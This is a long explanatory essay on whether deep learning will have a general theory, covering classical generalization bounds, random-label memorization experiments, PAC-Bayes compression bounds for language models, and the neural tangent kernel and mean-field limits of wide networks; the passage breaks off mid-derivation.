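# Will There Be a General Theory of Deep Learning? The Search Compared with Economics, Ecology and Sociology

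## What would count as a general theory of deep learning?

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that trains neural networks with many layers. It underlies chatbots, image generators, speech recognition and most of what people now call artificial intelligence. Engineers found its methods largely by trial and error. Since the middle of the twentieth century, mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists have been trying to explain why such methods work. Practice has still far outpaced the understanding of how large networks learn, as Huang and Deng (2026) observe at the start of their November review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

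The gap has practical consequences for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers currently check for alignment mostly by testing finished models, because they have no theory they can use to predict what a network will do in untested situations.

### A network small enough to write out

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it. Suppose someone wants to predict a house's daily electricity use from the outdoor temperature x, in degrees Celsius. Use goes up on cold days because of the heating and on hot days because of the air conditioning. Two neurons are enough to express that:

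f(x) = a₁ · max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x + b₂) + c

Each "max" term is a neuron. It gives zero until its input crosses a threshold, then rises in a straight line. The seven adjustable numbers (a₁, a₂, w₁, w₂, b₁, b₂ and c) are the network's parameters, or loosely its weights. If w₁ is −1 and b₁ is 15, the first neuron gives the number of degrees below 15. If w₂ is 1 and b₂ is −22, the second gives the number of degrees above 22. The weights start out random, and training has to find good ones.

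For that it needs a measure of error, the loss. A common choice is the squared difference between the prediction and the truth. Say the meter showed 30 kilowatt-hours on a day when it was 5 degrees outside, and the network currently has c = 10 and a₁ = 1. It predicts 10 + 10 = 20, so the loss is 10 squared, or 100. Gradient descent now asks how the loss would change if each weight moved a little, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. For a₁ the slope is 2 × (20 − 30) × 10 = −200. With a step size (the "learning rate") of 0.001, a₁ goes from 1 to 1.2, the prediction from 20 to 22, and the loss from 100 to 64. In practice all seven weights move at once, the computer averages the slopes over many days, and the whole thing repeats thousands of times. In symbols:

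θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes and η for the learning rate.

The width of a layer is the number of neurons in it, which is two here. Depth is the number of layers, each taking the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. In Imbue's *Learning mechanics*, an April 2026 interview, the physicist Jamie Simon says a depth of 100 and a width of 10,000 are fairly typical of a large language model. Such a model can have hundreds of billions of weights, but the update rule is still the one above, apart from some refinements.

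Now suppose the householder has a year of readings, trains the network on 300 days (the training data) and holds back the other 65 (the test data). Generalization is how well the trained network does on data it was not trained on, here the 65 test days. A network with thousands of neurons could fit its curve to all 300 readings, flukes included, and be badly wrong about the next day. Modern networks are often big enough to fit their training data this closely, yet they tend to generalize well. Theorists have struggled with that fact more than with almost any other.

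### Why the update rule is not already the theory

Nothing is hidden in the example or in the largest models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients: an architecture, a dataset, a task (the loss to minimize) and a learning rule. A developer can write down all four and record every weight at every step. The paper argues that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the situation to that of a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe and can move any atom at will, but still has to explain how the whole universe behaves.

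Given the data and the starting weights, the update rule determines every fact about a trained network, so one could argue that it is already a general theory of deep learning. But in most cases, the only way to get a prediction from it is to train the network and look at the result. This is like finding the pressure in a tire by following each molecule of air inside it.

A theory has to be shorter than the thing it explains. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, using the example of an idealized pendulum, where one equation and the starting conditions replace an endless table of positions. They add that compression alone isn't enough, since zipping a file doesn't help anyone understand it. The blog post *Thoughts on learning mechanics* points out that deep learning is in an odd position. Physicists usually found the special cases before the deeper law, as they found Newton's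 mechanics before relativity, whereas in deep learning people wrote the bottom-level law themselves and lack the laws above it.

### Three levels of theory

"Theory" covers very different things, so it helps to separate three levels. Physics has clear examples of each.

An empirical regularity is a measured pattern that holds across many cases, whether or not anyone can explain it. Robert Boyle published one in 1662, when he reported that halving the volume of a fixed amount of air at constant temperature doubles its pressure. He likened air to a heap of little springs but did not properly derive the pattern. Daniel Bernoulli derived it in 1738 by treating air as particles in motion, but most physicists ignored his derivation for another century.

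A mid-level theory is a tested explanation of a limited class of phenomena, with a stated range of validity. For example, engineers use the theory of elastic beams to calculate how far a beam will sag under a load, given its shape and the stiffness of its material. If the beam is fixed at one end and has a weight at the other, the sag grows with the cube of the length, so a beam twice as long sags eight times as far. Engineers also know that the theory works only if the beam is slender, the bending is slight, and the material springs back when the load is removed.

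A general theory is one set of principles from which researchers can derive and predict the main phenomena of a field. Statistical mechanics is a familiar example. It models matter as a vast number of particles that obey simple laws, and predicts their average behavior without tracking any single particle. Boyle's law follows almost immediately. Halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure because the molecules strike each bit of wall twice as often. The same principles yield the heat capacities of solids and the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism. Statistical mechanics hasn't replaced beam theory, which engineers still use to design bridges instead of starting from atoms.

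The best known of deep learning's many regularities are the scaling laws, formulas that describe how a model's loss falls predictably as its size, data and computing budget grow. Simon and colleagues report that no existing framework can robustly derive the exponents in these laws in realistic settings. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) argues that machine learning should judge work more by its ideas and less by benchmark scores or theorems. Its definition of an idea helps clarify what a mid-level theory might look like, since it requires a mechanism, the conditions where the idea applies and where it should fail, and a predicted pattern that someone could look for in a real model.

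Diaz-Rodriguez gives a hypothetical example of a small claim with a clear test. The mathematics of a single attention layer (the component that language models use to relate words to one another) suggests that a longer prompt should keep a model's output closer to the prompt's topic. The similarity between prompt and output should therefore rise as prompts grow from 10 to 200 tokens, or word fragments. A flat or falling trend would refute the claim. An older kind of network without attention, run as a control, should show no rise.

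Simon and colleagues are encouraged by historical cases in which regularities led to deeper theories. Kepler, Snell, Hooke, Ohm and others found their laws by measurement, and the explanations came later. This is a fair point about physics, but the list includes only laws that were eventually explained, so it doesn't show how often a field collects regularities for a century and never gets further.

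### Four tests

Theories of deep learning can be as different as a limit theorem about infinitely wide networks and a curve fitted to training runs. Four tests help to compare them: coverage, derivation, prediction and use.

Coverage is the range of architectures, data and aspects of behavior that the theory applies to. One can solve the two-neuron network above on paper, but someone would still have to show that the solution carries over to a language model.

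The derivation criterion is whether a result follows from the training process or was fitted to measurements afterwards. A fitted formula can be extremely accurate, but there is little reason to trust it outside the measured range. A derivation comes with assumptions, so one can check whether they still hold there.

A theory passes the test of prediction if it led people to expect something before they saw it. Deep learning has many famous puzzles, but a theorist who sets out to reproduce one knows the answer in advance and can keep adjusting the assumptions until the theory produces it. Diaz-Rodriguez warns reviewers against accepting vague or after-the-fact patterns for a similar reason. Explaining a known fact can still support a theory. Astronomers had known about the drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it in 1915, and the explanation counted heavily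 in favor of general relativity because he could not tune the theory to fit the number. But deep learning researchers have less excuse than astronomers for relying on old facts, since a new experiment often only requires training another network.

The simplest of the four criteria is use, meaning whether anyone who builds or checks networks acts differently because of the theory. A theory can be useful without meeting the other criteria, or meet them without being useful. Developers use scaling laws to decide how to spend their computing budgets, although nobody has derived those laws for the models they train. Some elegant theorems follow rigorously from the training process but have never changed what an engineer does.

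A theory can be useful and still fail half of these tests, as Boyle's law did in 1662. Its coverage was narrow and it had no real derivation, but it predicted well, since anyone with one measurement of a trapped gas could calculate its pressure at another volume. A general theory ought to pass all of the tests.

### What the optimists ask for

Simon and thirteen colleagues give the most explicit recent statement of the goal. They believe a theory of training is already emerging and propose to call it "learning mechanics", after classical and statistical mechanics. They list seven requirements that it should meet.

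- It should be fundamental, and start from a first-principles description of training. Theorists may make assumptions about the weights along the way, but have to explain those too in the end.
- It should be mathematical, with unambiguous quantitative statements about important properties of networks.
- It should be predictive, in that simple and repeatable measurements support its claims.
- It should be comprehensive, and cover the training process, the hidden representations (what the inner layers compute) and the final weights in a single picture.
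- It should be intuitive, and prefer simple insight to technical difficulty.
- It should be useful. Among the concrete goals are far less hand-tuning of settings such as the learning rate, tools for designing datasets, and rigorous foundations for AI safety work.
- It should be humble, and explicit about where it breaks down. They expect it to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks, so the electricity example may well be a case they are prepared to lose.

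Four of these match the tests above, though one matches only loosely. Simon and colleagues call a theory predictive if it agrees with experiment, which it could do by reproducing curves that were already known. The test of prediction used here is stricter because it requires the prediction to come before the result.

Comprehensiveness has caused the most argument of any requirement, because of what proponents of learning mechanics leave out of it. They say the theory should not aim to describe everything, since a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. They also place a model's capabilities, personality and goals at a different level, a kind of psychology, with learning mechanics as the physics far below. A LessWrong reviewer concludes in *Quick paper review* that even a complete success would describe important aspects of deep learning without being a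 theory of deep learning as a whole, and that it would not reveal the algorithm inside any particular network.

Much of this dispute is over which phenomena count as the main ones. No general theory describes everything; statistical mechanics, for example, doesn't explain what a steam engine is for. A mature learning mechanics would qualify as a general theory if the main phenomena are loss curves, the effects of width and learning rate, and the statistics of what the layers represent. It would not qualify if they also include what a given model will do when a user gives it an unfamiliar task, a kind of question that people who work on alignment care a great deal about.

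### Whether to expect one at all

In the interview with Imbue, Simon describes the current results as pockets of order in a complicated subject, and expects researchers to expand and connect them into something like a comprehensive theory within the next decade or so. Physics has more precedents for this than other sciences do. A commenter under the LessWrong review took up the comparison with biology and psychology, asking whether either would ever have its own theory.

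Economics, ecology and sociology have studied systems with many interacting parts for generations, but none has a general theory that most of its practitioners accept. They do have partial theories that people rely on. Economists know a good deal about how to design an auction, ecologists about how predators and prey drive each other's numbers up and down, and sociologists have what Robert Merton called theories of the middle range. Deep learning is younger than these fields and has the advantage that its equations are known exactly. But its networks learn from text and images that come out of the same untidy human world those fields study. Researchers may find a general theory of deep learning in time, or the subject may continue to rely on partial ones.

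## Why did classical learning theory fail to explain neural networks?

Machine learning had a general theory of generalization decades before deep learning took over the field. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proved the central theorem of statistical learning theory in 1971. The theorem holds for any source of data and follows from very few assumptions, but it gives almost no information about the networks people now use.

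### How a generalization bound works

Suppose the householder with the electricity meter writes down a prediction rule before looking at any readings, then counts the days when the rule is off by more than 5 kilowatt-hours. If it misses on 10% of 300 days, its long-run miss rate is probably near 10%, just as a poll of 300 voters gives a rough idea of an election. This reasoning fails for training, which picks the rule after seeing the readings. With enough rules to choose from, one of them will fit all 300 days by luck.

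A generalization bound limits how much luck can contribute. With high probability,

test error ≤ training error + a term that grows with the complexity of the class and shrinks with the amount of data

The class is the set of functions that training could have picked. For a neural network, that means every function the architecture can compute with some setting of its weights. In the simplest case the class has a finite number N of functions, there are m training examples, and the extra term is

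√((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

Here δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. With a million functions, 10,000 examples and a δ of 5%, the term is about 3 percentage points, so a function with 2% training error probably has at most 5% error on new data. Such bounds assume that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the new data.

A network's weights can vary continuously, so its class contains infinitely many functions and can't be measured by counting them. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced the count with what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Take straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side. Three points in a triangle have eight possible labelings, and a line can produce each one. No arrangement of four points allows this, so the VC dimension is 3. For neural networks,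 the VC dimension rises with the number of weights, but in other classes it can be unrelated to the number of parameters. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have one adjustable number and an infinite VC dimension.

The property that makes the bounds work is uniform convergence. A class has it if, for any tolerance ε and failure probability δ, there is a sample size m such that, whatever the source of the data, a random sample of m examples satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

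|true error of h − error of h on the sample| ≤ ε, for every function h in the class at once

The true error is the expected error on fresh data. Because the inequality holds for all the functions at once, it holds for whichever one training picks. The 1971 theorem states that a class of yes/no classifiers has this property exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and that smaller classes get tighter guarantees.

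If the extra term exceeds 100 percentage points, the bound is vacuous, since no error rate can be higher than 100%. Bounds for large networks were usually vacuous, but theorists could still hope that they were merely loose. Perhaps gradient descent reaches only a small, simple part of what a network can express, and a better measure of complexity would show this.

### Networks that memorize random labels

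Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that hope with a simple experiment. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes such as "frog" and "truck", and replaced every label with a random one. Then they trained standard networks on it with the same settings as before. They did the same with ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes. These are the results for two versions of a network called Inception, without any of the usual techniques against overfitting:

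| Images | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images, since the labels had no pattern to learn. Training took only slightly longer than with true labels. The CIFAR-10 networks could even memorize labels for images made of random pixels.

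The two CIFAR-10 runs used the same architecture, images and training method, so any complexity measure that depends only on those has the same value in both. With random labels, training error was 0% and test error was about 90%, so a valid bound on test error must add at least 90 points to the training error. The same term applies to the run with the true labels, where training error was also 0%. The bound for that run is therefore at least 90%, the error rate of guessing, although its actual test error was 14%.

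The argument rules out the VC dimension as an explanation. It also rules out Rademacher complexity, which depends on the images but measures how well the class of functions can fit random labels on them. Uniform stability, a measure of how much the result of training depends on any single example, fails too because it ignores the labels.

Another possible explanation was regularization, the use of techniques that discourage complicated solutions. One example is weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero. Zhang and colleagues found that regularization helps but can't be the main reason for generalization. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed above 85% without it, and an ImageNet network using two such techniques still memorized 91% of the random labels. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct points in d dimensions. For the householder's 300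 days, 601 weights would be enough to reproduce any readings if no two days had the same temperature.

None of this contradicts the 1971 theorem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the theorem guarantees good generalization for simple classes and leaves open what happens with complex ones. Neural networks turned out to be too complex for the guarantee to apply.

### Bounds that got worse with more data

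The random-label experiment still allowed one kind of bound, based on properties of the particular trained network, because those properties differ between true and random labels. Several groups derived such bounds. Their extra term typically grows with the size of the trained weights and the distance the weights have moved from their starting values. It shrinks as the square root of the number of examples increases and as the margin increases. The margin is the amount by which the score for the right class exceeds the highest score for any other class.

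Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, checked how uniform convergence bounds change as the amount of training data increases. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 neurons on images of handwritten digits, and stopped each run when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. With m training examples, the test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times the data, the test error therefore drops to about 37% of its previous value, and the bounds become at least 4.8 times as large.

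The bounds grew because the weights moved further from their starting values as the number of training examples, m, increased, and the square root of m in the denominator was not enough to offset this. On the Locus Lab website, the two researchers write that the bounds falsely indicate that a network is simply memorizing the additional examples. The result is less clear-cut than it sounds, because these runs updated the weights after every image, and the bounds behaved better when each update used a larger batch.

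### A classifier that fails on its own training set, flipped

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that no amount of tightening would help, and they built an example to prove it. In one version of it, there are 100 training examples in two classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.2 for class +1 and −0.2 for class −1, and a million noise coordinates, which are random and independent of the class. The noise coordinates are each tiny, but their squares add up to about 32.

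The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means class +1. All the weights start at zero, and training takes a single gradient step, which adds each example, multiplied by its class, to the weights. The signal weight becomes 100 × 0.2 = 20. The noise weights become the sum of 100 random patterns, so the classifier has in effect stored the noise of every training example.

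For a new example from class +1, the signal contributes 20 × 0.2 = 4. The example's noise is unrelated to the stored patterns, so the million small products nearly cancel, typically adding or subtracting about 0.3. The total is close to 4 and the answer is right, as it is for practically every new example.

For a training example from class +1, the signal again contributes 4, and the noise adds about 32 because it matches one of the stored patterns, for a total of about 36. If we flip the sign of all the noise coordinates and leave the signal alone, the total becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier wrongly predicts class −1. The same happens, with signs reversed, for examples from class −1. The classifier therefore gets every example in the flipped training set wrong, even though it is right about nearly all new data.

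Each training set has a flipped partner that is exactly as probable, because random noise is as likely to come out one way as the other. Uniform convergence allows for a small share δ of unlucky datasets, say 5%, but breaking up every pair would require discarding at least half of all datasets. Some pairs therefore remain, and a classifier trained on one set in such a pair has a true error near 0% but an error of 100% on the flipped set. The smallest valid ε is then close to 100 percentage points. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that this holds even if the class contains only the classifiers that training produces, all of which generalize well.

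The example is artificial, but the researchers found the same effect in an ordinary two-layer network with 100,000 hidden neurons. The network had to tell which of two spheres a point was on. The spheres had the same center, and one was slightly larger than the other. When the researchers moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points, although it did well on new points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have small irregularities around the training examples.

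The proof covers only training without explicit regularization, so uniform convergence might still work with it. The definition of uniform convergence also counts gaps in both directions, including the harmless case in which a classifier does worse on the sample than on new data. A bound that ignored this case could avoid the proof's conclusion, but Nagarajan and Kolter show that the existing candidates, PAC-Bayes bounds, do not avoid it in their examples.

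### Wilson's defense of the old theory

PAC-Bayes bounds date from the 1990s. The first half of the name stands for "probably approximately correct", and the second refers to a prior, a weight P(h) that someone assigns to each function h before seeing the data. In a simple version that Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses for error rates, the extra term for n training examples is

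√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

This is nearly the formula for a finite class, with 1/P(h) in place of the number of functions. The penalty now depends on the function that training produced, however large the class is. A natural prior favors functions with short descriptions. With such a prior, if a compressed file of C bits can reproduce the network, ln(1/P(h)) is at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

Unlike the VC dimension, the formula can give different results for a network trained on CIFAR-10's true labels and one that memorized random labels. The Inception network in the random-label experiment had about 1.65 million weights. Stored at 32 bits each, they give a penalty of more than 1,900 percentage points. If the network trained on true labels could be compressed to one kilobyte without losing accuracy, the penalty would be about 24 points, low enough for a meaningful guarantee. The network that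 memorized random labels cannot be compressed that far, because reproducing 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes at least 166,000 bits. Its penalty is therefore at least 107 points, so the bound is rightly vacuous.

Wilson concludes that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. He cites a 2022 bound that guarantees, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of weights has an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. He also shows that polynomials share the supposedly mysterious behavior of neural networks. A polynomial with powers up to 150 can fit pure noise exactly, but if higher powers carry a heavier penalty, it fits simple data with a simple curve. His general recipe is to combine a very flexible class of models with a soft preference for simple solutions.

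Wilson is right that memorizing noise and generalizing well are compatible, and that a decades-old formula can describe both, but it is doubtful that this amounts to an explanation. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bound is tight only if a function that is simple under the chosen prior fits the data. Simplicity depends on the language of description, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that such a function will fit photographs of frogs and trucks. Wilson replies that both real-world data and neural networks tend toward short descriptions. There is evidence for this claim about the world and about training, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks seem to be more strongly biased toward compressible solutions.

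The guarantee also often covers a different network from the one people use. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) notes that an earlier bound for Meta's LLaMA 2 applies to a version with weights rounded to 2 bits and may not hold for the original. In the linear example, deleting the million noise weights leaves a tiny classifier with an excellent bound, but Nagarajan and Kolter prove that no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier.

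### Bounds for language models

Researchers have since extended these methods to language models, but a non-vacuous bound can still be weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives an upper bound of 14.84 bits per token on the loss of GPT-2, a small language model. The measured loss is 7.37, and picking tokens uniformly at random would give 15.62.

The best bounds are much tighter, mainly because of better compression. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) set the previous record by rounding each weight to 4 bits. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) got closer to 1 bit per weight by describing the training process instead of the finished weights. A student model generates candidate texts, and a teacher model that learns from real data picks the ones the student will train on. The trained student can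 be rebuilt from its starting point and the list of picks, which is short if the two models mostly agree.

For models with up to billions of weights, this method gives bounds that tighten as the models grow, provided the training data grow in proportion. These bounds change in the right direction, which those of 2019 did not. The method also correctly implies that a model will gradually overfit if it trains on the same text many times. But the guarantee applies to the student rather than the teacher, and nobody can compute it from a finished model without running the teacher-student training.

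*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) gives bounds for a later stage of training, in which a model practices on problems with checkable answers. It compresses only the changes that this stage made to a model with 4 billion weights. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy. But the bound takes the pretrained model as given, so it does not explain where most of the model's abilities come from. Other work improves the inequality used to calculate the bounds. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers, gets tighter guarantees by using a form of the bound that earlier compression studies of language models had not tried.

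These bounds are of little use to someone who only wants to know a model's error rate. A fresh test set of 10,000 examples can estimate the rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence and no compression. Both methods assume that future data will resemble past data, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds fail when the data change and there are no labeled examples from the new source. This is a serious limitation for alignment, where the worry is often about situations that nobody has tested.

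The newer bounds are useful mostly as explanations. They show that large networks can be far simpler than their number of weights suggests, and that this simplicity is enough to account for much of their success on new data of the same kind. But the simplicity is measured after training, and the bounds don't explain how gradient descent finds such networks. That requires a theory of training, which theorists first worked out for networks of infinite width.

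## What do the infinite-width theories explain?

An infinitely wide network is in most ways easier to analyze than a real one. When a layer has enough neurons, their random differences average out, and theorists can describe the layer as a whole. Simon and colleagues compare this to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for an infinite number of molecules and then apply to the air in an ordinary tank.

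There are two main ways to take this limit, and they lead to very different theories. The two ways differ only in how much the network scales down its output as the number of neurons grows.

### Dividing by √N

Take the network that predicts electricity use from temperature, but with N neurons instead of two. Leaving out the constant c, its output is

f(x) = (1/√N) · Σ aᵢ · max(0, wᵢx + bᵢ)

where the sum runs over the neurons. Suppose the temperature x is in units that keep it near 1, and the weights start as random numbers of about that size, some positive and some negative. With N = 10,000 most of the terms cancel, and the sum comes to about 100, much as the numbers of heads and tails in 10,000 coin flips typically differ by about 100. Dividing by √N, which is also 100, leaves an output of about 1. The same holds at any width, so the untrained output neither explodes nor vanishes as the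 network grows.

Now suppose training has to raise the output by 1. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that helps, so the changes add up instead of canceling. If every weight moves by 0.01, the sum changes by roughly 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 and the output by 1. The network has learned something by moving each weight by only about 1% of its size. With a million neurons, 0.1% would be enough.

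Because the weights barely move, a straight-line approximation describes the network well:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

θ₀ stands for the starting weights and ∇f for the slopes of the output with respect to each weight. The approximation leaves out products of small changes, such as the change in aᵢ times the change in wᵢ, which is about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Summed over 10,000 neurons and divided by 100, these products come to 0.01, compared with a total change of 1. The error shrinks further as N grows. The output is now linear in the weights, so training becomes a form of linear regression, although the output can still be a complicated curve as a function of temperature.

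### The neural tangent kernel

The slopes at the start of training determine how much training on one example changes the predictions for others. In the two-neuron network, gradient descent increased a₁, which raised the prediction for 5 degrees by 2 kilowatt-hours. The same change raised the prediction for 10 degrees by only 1 kilowatt-hour, because the first neuron's output is half as large there. It didn't affect the prediction for 25 degrees, where that neuron's output is zero.

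The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, adds up such effects over all the weights:

K(x, x′) = Σ ∂f(x)/∂θₚ · ∂f(x′)/∂θₚ

Each term multiplies the slope of the output at x by the slope at x′, for one weight θₚ. K measures how similar two inputs are from the network's point of view, since it is large when their outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. A small gradient step on an example x′ with the correct answer y′ changes the prediction at x by

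2η · K(x, x′) · (y′ − f(x′))

For a₁ alone, K(10, 5) is 5 × 10 = 50. With a learning rate η of 0.001 and an error of 10, the formula gives 2 × 0.001 × 50 × 10 = 1, as above.

In a finite network, K depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that both effects disappear when the layers of a fully connected network (one where each neuron receives all the previous layer's outputs) become infinitely wide. In the two-layer case, K is an average over N random neurons, and such an average settles on a fixed value as N grows. K then keeps that value throughout training, because the weights hardly move. That value depends only on the depth of the network, the type of neuron and the size of the starting weights, so theorists can calculate it without training a network.

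With a fixed K and a squared-error loss, training is equivalent to kernel regression, a method that statisticians already understood well. The fully trained network computes

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σ cⱼ · K(x, xⱼ)

where f₀ is the untrained network, the sum runs over the training examples xⱼ, and the coefficients cⱼ are the ones that make f fit every training example exactly. The householder's forecast for tomorrow would be the untrained network's guess plus a weighted sum of tomorrow's similarities to the 300 training days.

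This result explains why large networks usually reach a near-perfect fit, which had puzzled theorists because a neural network's loss, as a function of its weights, generally has many dips where gradient descent could get stuck. In the NTK limit the loss is a single bowl. Jacot and colleagues also proved that, for inputs on the surface of a sphere, K has a property that guarantees an exact fit to any labels. An infinitely wide network would therefore memorize random labels, as the finite networks of Zhang and colleagues did.

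The kernel also determines the order in which a network learns. Any error on the training data is a mixture of patterns, and the error along each pattern shrinks as e^(−λt), where t is training time and λ follows from K and the data. On images of handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues measured a λ of 0.0457 for the first pattern, an almost constant offset across images, and 0.00108 for the second. The network therefore corrects the offset about 42 times as fast as the second pattern. Patterns with a small λ tend to be noisy, which is a reason to stop training early.

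Later theorists used the kernel and the statistics of the data to predict the average test error. Such predictions are more informative than generalization bounds. According to Simon and colleagues, the predictions are accurate for linearized networks, and the same mathematics reproduces some scaling laws.

### Where the kernel fails

Theorists then had to check whether real networks are wide enough for the theory to apply. Jacot and colleagues tested small cases. In a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, K stayed almost fixed over 200 training steps, but with 500 neurons per layer it grew noticeably. On a problem with four training points, even networks with 50 neurons per layer gave outputs close to the predicted distribution.

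Photographs are a harder test. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, showed how to compute the exact kernel for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. The kernel of an 11-layer network classified 77% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Their kernels came within 5% of the accuracy of the matching finite networks when those networks were trained without common aids such as adding slightly altered copies of the training images. *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) describes this gap as fairly large.

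Infinite-width kernels sometimes do better than finite networks. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that kernels beat ordinary fully connected networks on CIFAR-10. Averaging the predictions of several finite networks closed the gap, so most of it came from the randomness of their starting weights. But finite convolutional networks that also pooled each filter's results over the whole image did better than their kernels, and were the strongest networks in the comparison. The best NTK accuracy was 83.7% for this type of network and 61.5% for the fully connected type.

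Lee and colleagues found other signs that the NTK is incomplete. Large learning rates and weight decay, both common in practice, made even wide networks depart from the kernel's predictions. A related kernel, which describes networks where only the last layer learns, usually did better than the NTK, although the NTK is meant to describe the training of every layer. They also linearized a convolutional network with pooling and trained it directly. After more than ten million steps, its training accuracy was still below 90% and its test accuracy was about 70%.

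The NTK limit lacks feature learning, which is change in a network's internal representations during training. A hidden neuron in this limit responds to a given image almost exactly as it did before training. The lower layers still contribute to learning, as Jacot and colleagues point out, because their tiny changes add up across many neurons. But no neuron turns from a random filter into an edge detector, as neurons in real image classifiers do. The network can only reweight the random features it started with. This is inefficient when the answer depends on only a few directions in high-dimensional data, and theorists have proved for several such problems that feature-learning networks need fewer examples than kernel methods.

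Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that this behavior comes from the scale of a model's output rather than from infinite width. They multiplied the output by a factor α. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights changes the output a lot, so training finishes before the weights have moved far. Almost any model behaves this way if its output starts near zero, even if it has few weights. They called this lazy training, and found that standard convolutional networks performed worse as they became lazier, until they were no better than some classical linear methods.

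Simon and colleagues repeated one of these experiments with only 200 neurons. They trained the network to match the outputs of another network with three neurons. With α = 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the directions of the three neurons. With α = 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

The NTK does best on the test of derivation, since its predictions follow from the update rule with explicit assumptions. It also predicts well for networks that are lazy enough. Its main weakness is coverage, because it leaves out the feature learning that makes deep networks worth using. It may still describe fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished language model to a narrower purpose, since Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning happens in a nearly linear regime. The theory has also had some practical use in methods that estimate which training examples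 influenced a given output.

### Dividing by N

The alternative is to divide the output by N instead of √N, which makes it a plain average over the neurons. This is the comparison for N = 10,000:

| | Divide by √N | Divide by N |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output before training | 1 | 0.01 |
| Movement of each weight that changes the output by 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Size of what the linear approximation leaves out | 0.01 | 1 |

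In the right-hand column, each weight has to move by about its own size. The linear approximation fails because the part it leaves out is as large as the part it keeps. The neurons come to respond to different inputs than they did at the start, so the network learns features at any width. The learning rate has to increase in proportion to N, since each weight now has only a ten-thousandth of its neuron's influence on the output. In Chizat and colleagues' terms, the left-hand column is the right-hand column with α = 100.

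In the spring of 2018, four groups worked out the consequences for two-layer networks. They treated each neuron as a particle whose position is its list of weights. In the electricity network, the position has three coordinates, a, w and b. Since the output is an average over the neurons, it depends only on how many neurons are in each region. A density ρ over the space of possible neurons therefore describes the whole network, and training changes this density. Physicists call such a description a mean-field theory, because each particle responds to the average effect of all the others.

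Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, derived the equation of motion. Write s(x; θ) for the output of a neuron with weights θ, so that f is the average of s. Expanding the squared error (y − f)² gives y² − 2yf + f². Averaged over the data, the loss is then

constant + 2 · (average of V(θ) over neurons) + (average of U(θ, θ′) over pairs of neurons)

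V(θ) is minus the average of y · s(x; θ), so it is low for neurons whose output tends to go along with the right answer. U(θ, θ′) is the average of s(x; θ) · s(x; θ′), which is high for two neurons that do the same job. Each neuron moves downhill on the sum of its own V and its average U with all the others:

Ψ(θ) = V(θ) + average of U(θ, θ′) over the density ρ

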